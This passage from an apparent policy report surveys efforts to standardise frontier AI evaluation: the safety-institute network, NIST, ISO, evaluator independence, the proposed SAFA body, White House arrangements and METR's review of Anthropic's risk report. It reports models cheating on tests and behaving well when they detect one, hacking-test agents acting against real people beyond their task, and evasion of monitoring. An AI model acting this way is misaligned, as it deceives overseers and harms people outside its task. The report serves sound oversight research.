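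The guide does not settle how to score an answer that a model got by cheating. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 10 of those 60, an evaluator could report 60%, count the 10 as failures and report 50%, or exclude them from the total and report about 56%. The right choice depends on what the test is meant to measure. Finding a loophole doesn't show that a model can do mathematics, but it may be part of the skill that a hacking test measures.

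If a model mentions that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it might affect the result. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and the members say that how to measure this is still being researched. They can therefore agree on what evaluators should disclose, but not yet on how to correct a score for a model's awareness of the test.

### Whether to start with the easier part

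The guide covers only part of one of the four kinds of test that developers use, and judgements about danger also depend on the other three. It also leaves out interpretation, so an evaluator can follow every step and still have no agreed way to decide whether a score is worrying. The Network's members reached agreement partly by avoiding the subjects they would have found hardest to agree on.

They reasonably explain that new third-party evaluators will probably begin with automated tests. The pilot supports this choice, since even experienced institutes at first disagreed on school mathematics, and evaluators who cannot reproduce a simple test are unlikely to agree on a complicated one. Drug regulators also settled their animal studies one at a time. Much of the advice on logs, AI judges and separate data will also be useful for agents, which UK AISI says will get particular attention in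 the next guidance.

But agent testing was already urgent. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered the tests' design. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

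The July guide advises evaluators to make tests realistic and to switch off internet access where it isn't essential. The choice is easy for a multiple-choice test, but the two pieces of advice conflict for a hacking agent, which may look less capable without internet access than it would be in an attacker's hands. The Network had run a joint exercise on agents a year earlier, so its members had some basis for at least provisional advice.

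Delaying guidance on how to interpret results is harder to defend than delaying guidance on test methods. Methods for testing agents should improve with experience, so later guidance on them may well be better. But agreement on thresholds may become harder as models approach them. The institutes have reason to be cautious, because a shared threshold would look like regulation and most of them have no power to regulate. They could still agree on a smaller step, such as asking evaluators to state in advance what result would change their conclusions. France's paper already recommends something similar.

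### Other texts on testing

The Network built its guide on NIST AI 800-2, a draft presented in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard and checklist on the conditions for independent evaluation (Transluce, *Governance*). ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, and have published its first specification (ISO, 2025). UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the institute's views on how companies should develop advanced models.

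| Text | Who writes it | How they settle the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network guide | Public institutes from nine countries and the EU | Discussion among members, with no published vote | About seven months from the San Diego meeting to the guide |
| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST invites public comments and decides what to change | Draft in January 2026, comments until 31 March; still a draft when the Network cited it in July |
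| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum, which the non-profit tester Transluce chairs | Evaluators work together in the Forum | Released in December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | Experts from national standards bodies | Working groups draft, then national bodies vote | One part published in November 2025; others still in progress |
| UK AISI paper | UK AISI | The institute gives its own view and invites developers to work with it | Published in October 2026, three weeks after the prime minister announced the policy |

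AI companies release models faster than most of these bodies reach agreement. Between the February list and the July guide, UK AISI published evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and by late September it was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. Advice to keep logs or separate tuning data will stay useful through many releases. Advice on compute budgets may not, because UK AISI found in mid-2026 that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the best models appeared to improve.

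#### NIST and ISO

NIST wrote AI 800-2 for outside evaluators and for technical staff at companies that build or use AI. The draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's guide follows the first two closely but has no equivalent of the third, even though three of the eight points from San Diego concern reporting. NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and illustrates them with 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

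NIST asked commenters which of its practices were established and which were emerging. It does not plan to publish the replies, so readers may not learn which objections it rejected. The IEEE's minutes, by contrast, recorded objections in detail. Some commenters have released their own replies to NIST. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and other civil society groups praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and hoped NIST would strengthen and expand the work.

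ISO has the most formal procedure. A joint working group from its committees on AI and on software engineering is responsible for the first published part (ISO, 2025). National bodies voted on the final draft between 9 June and 4 August 2025, according to the draft's cover. A technical specification of this kind needs two-thirds of the votes cast by participating countries, compared with the 75% required by the IEEE. The published part is a 34-page overview of how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. It costs 159 Swiss francs, while the Network's guide is free.

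ISO plans to cover some of what the Network left out, but this work is at an earlier stage. ISO registered a project on red-teaming in April 2025, and it was still at the same formal stage in March 2026. According to ISO, a working group has prepared a draft of a further part, which will cover the quality and safety of systems that generate text. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an analysis from the University of Oxford, finds that international standards are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind and do not keep pace with it. It recommends combining the standards' systematic approach with the more specific methods in companies' safety frameworks.

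NIST has tried to speed up formal standard-setting by writing "zero drafts", early texts that a standards body can take over. NIST's *Outline* for a zero draft on AI testing put specific test methods in an appendix because they varied so much and some were immature. The Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, asked in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, also in an appendix, and pointed to practices it had already documented. Its proposal would bring in people who know how to test the most capable models, but it would also give developers a large part in writing the tests that others use to judge them. Drug companies have a similar role in ICH, but only regulators can adopt the final text there.

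#### Rules for the evaluators themselves

AEF-1 instead deals with whether readers can trust the people doing the testing. An evaluator could follow the Network's guide perfectly and still choose favourable tests because the developer pays it or may hire its staff. The Forum planned to launch its standard at an event with speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and other testing and research organisations, so the rules come largely from people who would have to follow them.

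In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the rules have serious gaps. They cover an evaluator's current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. They require evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but do not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a highly paid job there.

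The Forum could close most of these gaps by tightening its rules, for example by requiring a waiting period after employment. But Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model. AEF-1 cannot fix that, because the developer decides who gets access. A developer could reduce the pressure by promising an evaluator access for several years, whatever the results.

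In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, an arrangement that several companies had said they supported. The letter calls for no frontier AI company to own or govern such an evaluator. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Each company should admit several evaluators and let them disclose where their conclusions differ. This would help against testing that is careless or swayed by the company, since several groups are harder to influence than one. More than 100 people signed the letter, but only the companies can put its conditions into practice.

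#### Guidance without a mandate

UK AISI's October paper shifts the focus from testing finished models to how companies build them. The institute argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some dangers now emerge during development. Testing a model just before release would be too late for those dangers. The institute wants to work with developers and other governments on practices that could later inform formal standards.

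The institute adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". This should make companies more willing to share what they know while the practices are still changing. The institute could not impose requirements on its own anyway. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In November, the parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed this lack of power among the gaps in British policy. For now, the institute can write detailed advice on how to test a model during development, but a developer can still refuse it access.

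## Agreements among AI developers and their planned standards body

Public institutes have to ask developers for access to AI models, but developers can give one another access at will. They have cooperated through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and two of them once tested each other's models. Three developers now plan to set up their own standards authority.

### The Frontier Model Forum

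Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. Its *Membership* page listed the same six companies in March 2026. New members must prove that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale and show a commitment to safety. These criteria keep the group small, which makes agreement easier, but they exclude most of the companies that might later have to follow its advice.

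The Frontier Model Forum also helps pay for research. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) puts this funding at more than $10 million and lists the Virology Capabilities Test among the projects. Although the Forum helped fund this shared test, the 2025 biology reports showed that the companies still had no shared protocol. The Forum considers some variety reasonable because, as *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains, developers choose methods partly according to their resources, what they expect a model to be able to do, and how they plan to release it.

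The members have gone further in warning one another about dangers. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and worrying capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and safety protocols.

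This agreement is easier to sustain than a promise to delay a product. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning helps rivals, and the sender usually gives up little by sharing it. A company could receive warnings without sending any, but in a group of six the others would probably notice. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account of how well it works.

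### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their findings in August.

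Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It also tested whether models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved more worryingly, especially when users asked for help with harmful tasks.

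OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but gave more false answers.

In the accuracy test, the choice of scoring rule can decide which company looks better. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions, answers 20 correctly and gets 10 wrong. Another declines 10, answers 40 correctly and gets 50 wrong. The second model looks better if the test counts correct answers but worse if it counts wrong ones. A company that knows how its model tends to answer can guess which rule will favor it.

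Each company used its own tests, so the exercise was not an interlaboratory comparison and could not show whether the two companies would get the same score for the same model on the same test. To find that out, both would have to run both sets of tests on models from each company and compare the answers item by item.

The companies said they were not aiming for exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better than the other's and had different access to them. A developer may also have trained its model to fix the faults that its own tests detect, which would make the model look better on those tests than on a rival's. Any such bias should have favoured Claude, which makes Anthropic's finding about o3 more credible. The exercise came too late to affect the release of the models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the findings came out.

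Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. Rivals can apparently keep safety testing separate from their commercial disputes, although the company that owns the model could still withdraw that access.

The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to probe how other models behave, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. A developer can run such tests without a rival's agreement, but without special access to the rival's models.

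### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A more ambitious plan began with Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he proposed an American standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, and would test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of its money, because it would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

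OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). No report of a launch had appeared by 6 December.

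Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. Opposition from Meta and Nvidia therefore helped produce a plan in which their competitors would write the standards.

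SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding what qualifications independent auditors need

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members think it lacks the resources to keep up. If both organisations tested models using the same protocol, they could check each other's results. However, having two testers could also let developers choose the more lenient one.

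Membership is also unsettled. The planners do not expect SAFA's first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation, and those developers could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Until then, Meta would belong to the Forum, which shares warnings, but not to SAFA, which would set the tests.

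### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private organisation funded by its member firms, but US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can demand members' records, fine them, suspend them or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

FINRA's power depends more on controlling who may do business than on fines. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect the fines it imposes, so a broker who has left the industry can often refuse to pay, while one who wants to keep working has to pay. Even expulsion needs government supervision. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision.

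Membership in brokers' associations was voluntary until 1983, when Congress effectively made it compulsory. A 1938 law had let the associations register with the SEC and bar members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. This gave most firms that dealt widely with other brokers a strong reason to join. Industry bodies can therefore attract members without a legal duty to join if outsiders lose something valuable, but the brokers needed a law to let them withhold the discounts.

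SAFA's planners have not explained what enforcement powers it would have (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The table compares what FINRA has with what SAFA could arrange by contract.

| | FINRA | SAFA without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to join | A firm generally cannot trade for the public otherwise | Reputation, or customers who insist on it |
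| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most of them | Whoever the founders choose |
| Access to records | Members must hand them over | Only what members agree to in a contract |
| Strongest penalty | Loss of the right to do business | Loss of membership, or of any money a member has deposited |

Contracts could give SAFA some power. Each member might deposit $50 million and lose it for releasing a model without the agreed tests. But a company that expected to earn an extra $500 million from an early release would still profit by breaking the rule. A company could also leave before its next model was ready. FINRA's threat of expulsion usually outweighs the gain from cheating, because a firm stands to lose its whole business.

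SAFA could still do well at tasks that need less enforcement. Auditors would want its qualification if customers asked for it, and developers would find a common incident form convenient. SAFA would have much more trouble making a member report an embarrassing incident or hold back a profitable model.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

The US government has made its own voluntary arrangements with developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to design a way to review frontier models before release. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days for each review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed version cut this to 30 after industry objected.

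Officials finished the framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers tests of how well models can hack. The administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) draws its account of the framework from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. Developers may submit a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

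Limiting employees' access would address the danger from internal use, which tests before public release usually miss because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. It would also make the review a greater burden on the developer, which might want to use the model for its own research during those 30 days.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government has a good reason to hide the questions in a hacking test, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. That reason does not apply to the number of attempts, the scoring rules or the definition of a covered model. Without those details, independent testers cannot reproduce the method, and the public cannot tell whether two companies got the same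 treatment.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. But Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company to improve their security before they became available again. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for a review has to consider the possible consequences of declining. The IETF cannot make a comparable threat, so developers' cooperation with this framework is weak evidence that they would follow a standards body without government backing.

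### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies agreed to set up:

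1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only a start, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

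The accord had no deadlines at first. In October, a White House task force adopted its charter and began a 120-day programme of work, which includes commissioning a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). In December, the task force agreed dates with the six companies. Each company promised to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

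These deadlines are easy to check because a company either has an auditor or does not, but it will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them also falls a month before the minimum standards are due. If each of the six companies then writes its own minimum standards, their auditors could all report that the standards were met while checking different things.

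SAFA could help by giving the auditors common criteria, but only three of the accord's six signatories are planning it. The accord is less specific than SAFA's plans and left companies free to decide what the controls would be, which may be why Meta and Nvidia signed it even though their leaders had opposed a federal regulator.

Developers have since signed another broad agreement. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others accepted ten principles for responsible AI after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

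### Would the standards shut out smaller companies?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them.

Large companies can afford tests that small ones cannot. A full set of tests costing $5 million per model would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $5 billion and 10% at one that earns $50 million. A large company may therefore support an expensive standard because it costs smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue, even if a cheaper test would be just as informative.

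SAFA's supporters could reply that it would cover only the most capable models, so most small companies would pay nothing. This is a good answer if the threshold reflects how dangerous a model is. But the founders' own body would choose the benchmarks that set the threshold, and a small company with one very capable model would still face the full cost. Basing fees on revenue and letting developers use free tests from public institutes would both reduce that cost.

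Leaving a company out can also hurt it. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Others think lighter scrutiny could help companies catch up with the leaders. Both could happen, since a bank might insist on a reviewed model while a small software firm might choose the cheapest one.

Open-weight models need some different rules because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies after an incident. A standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would exclude open-weight releases. That would benefit companies that sell closed models, but it would also address a real difference in risk. Outsiders could judge such a rule better if the standards body published the evidence for it and let open-weight developers take part in the decision.

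### Antitrust law

US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, including those they make through standards bodies. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost 394 to 390. The court refused to shield the leading steel company from liability, even though the association had no legal power and the vote followed its rules.

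Safety is not a general excuse for agreements that limit competition either. An engineers' society banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

The legal risk depends on what developers try to align. An agreement on how to count attempts or describe elicitation doesn't restrict anyone's sales and makes products easier to compare, so courts would probably see benefits in it. An agreement not to release any model above a certain score comes much closer to rivals agreeing to limit supply. A promise not to sell computing power to companies that refuse to join does too, and it would resemble the brokers' old discounts without the law that permitted them. Agreements on action are therefore the most exposed to lawsuits, as well as the hardest to reach.

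Developers can reduce the antitrust risk. The Forum says it limits its information sharing to comply with antitrust law. A 2004 law gives some protection to standards bodies that notify the government, operate openly, balance interests and allow appeals, but it does not protect the companies taking part. SAFA might not qualify if its founders kept control of membership and votes.

The government may also be sympathetic. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Companies can ask the enforcers for their views on a plan before carrying it out. But a friendly official cannot stop a competitor from suing, and a later administration may take a different view. Only Congress could give developers protection as firm as the brokers received in 1938.

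### Developers writing their own tests

The last objection is that companies should not write the tests that determine whether their own products look safe. According to Stan, Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Li reports that someone who had worked with the Forum was more cynical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution without solving the problem.

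Hassabis's argument about money and skills is a partial reply. Developers know the most about how to bring out a model's abilities, and few public bodies can afford the computing power for testing at the largest scale. Drug companies likewise help to write the tests for medicines. These points support giving developers a part in the drafting, but they do not show that developers should also have the final say.

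SAFA's planners have considered outsiders for senior posts. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Well-known advisers could improve the tests, but they could not protect the tests if the founders were free to overrule their advice or cut the budget after an unwelcome result.

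FINRA also gets its money from industry, but its rules require more public members than industry members on its board, and the SEC supervises it. SAFA could adopt a similar board rule without any new law. It could also fix members' fees several years ahead, let developers draft the tests, and give people with no stake in the companies the power to adopt them. The founders might then leave when a standard delayed one of their models, and they could still release the model, whereas a brokerage firm that left FINRA would have to stop trading.

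## What AI developers did with commitments nobody enforced

AI developers have made safety promises to governments since 2023, so their conduct is some guide to how they would treat an agreed test method that nobody could make them use. A voluntary commitment can fail if a company never joins, joins and does nothing, does the work but keeps the evidence private, or rewrites the promise when keeping it becomes a burden.

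Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made the first major set of commitments, eight in all, to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, and public reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws.

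The July text applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time. A company whose models stayed slightly less powerful than GPT-4 could argue that it had no obligations. The September text instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

In May 2024, a different group of 16 companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that they promised to assess their models' risks, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without protections, and apply the protections. They also agreed to explain how they would do this in frameworks published before the Paris summit in February 2025.

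### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what it had promised.

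Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, though two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then discussed the cases where they differed. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying how.

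| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

The average was 53%. Adobe's score is probably a misprint for 50%, which would make the published averages add up.

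All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for every type of risk on the White House's list. They were also the only two with agreements that let the US government's AI institute test their models.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. Protection of model weights scored worst, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 companies, but a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had published evidence.

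The commitment to reward people for reporting flaws is a better test of whether companies joined without acting. A company gains nothing by keeping a reward scheme secret, since outsiders have to know about it to send in reports. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34%. Secrecy cannot easily explain these zeros, so at least some of the eight had probably done little or nothing.

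The scoring could also be too generous. Companies that made no images or audio automatically got all four points for labelling AI-generated images and audio, worth 13.3%, which was Apple's entire score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company largely controlled the evidence about itself.

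In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* instead asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. Both methods share the weakness of relying on what companies choose to disclose. The White House commitments created no way to monitor compliance, whereas the 2026 accord at least calls for outside auditors.

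### Developers and countries that stayed outside

None of the White House signatories was Chinese. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which reportedly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several benchmarks after a training run costing under $6 million. The signatories now had a capable competitor that had not promised the White House any red-teaming or safety reports, and had probably never been asked to. Pistillo uses DeepSeek as an example of how falling costs increase the number of frontier developers, which makes any agreement limited to the current leaders less complete over time.

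The Beijing company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and 17 Chinese developers accepted a similar set of AI Safety Commitments in 2024, published by CAICT, a government research institute. They promised to set up ways to manage risk throughout a model's development and use, and to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Nobody could tell from such wording whether a Chinese baseline and an American threshold would hold back the same model.

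China is also outside the Network, so its institutes have not taken part in the joint tests. Chinese practice is harder to judge for outsiders who cannot read Chinese. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI but leaves out China's because Rost could not read the Chinese regulations.

Some Chinese experts want the same kind of checking that Western researchers recommend. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had one lead author from Beijing, one from Cambridge, and contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax. It examines how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by August 2026. Most had done better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or verifying compliance. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and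 near misses.

The paper recommends coordinating evaluations so that results are comparable, and checking whether companies carry out their safety commitments. Wang and colleagues also want companies to make commitments that the public can verify. However, the Chinese companies' contributions are not binding, and the study rates countries rather than companies, so it provides no evidence that any Chinese developer has kept its promises.

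### Changing a promise

A company can change a safety policy that it wrote itself. Anthropic introduced its frontier framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Such policies commit a company to stop developing and releasing more capable models if its protections are not good enough.

The safety advocate Nathan Calvin says the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that Anthropic added a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his criticisms and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who by Mowshowitz's account defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

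Amodei's reply suggests why a company's promise to stop even if its rivals continued was hard to keep. He argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively while its own models are among the best. A company that stopped alone would lose that position, like the only careful firm in the payoff tables. Anthropic would therefore have had a reason to drop the promise even if its leaders cared about safety as much as they had in 2023.

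Amodei also lists steps that he says helped safety at a real commercial cost, such as strict biological safeguards and support for a California AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Companies have also sometimes held back without outside compulsion. Cotra reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed some training after a series of incidents in 2026 in which models misbehaved. Anthropic therefore slowed down when it saw a specific problem, even though it had dropped a commitment to do so. But outsiders can't rely on a company's judgement as they could on a fixed rule.

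### What METR could check at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its safety claims more closely than most companies have, so its case shows how much even a willing developer leaves unresolved. It argues in published reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports.

In October 2026 METR published a review of one section of the August report, on the danger that a model might secretly work against the people using it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". METR had received drafts and other material when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) a year earlier. Anthropic could have redacted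 or vetoed the October review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Its evidence about misalignment comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, and tests of the models themselves.

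Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk had probably been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

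Misalignment is hard to rule out because a misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that well-aligned models always pass a certain test. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 3% if 60% of misaligned models would also pass, but to about 0.3% if only 5% of them would. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument is limited because a model could be aware of tests without anyone noticing. Limited capability is more reassuring for now, since a model that cannot carry out a dangerous plan is safe whatever its aims, but this may not be true of the next model.

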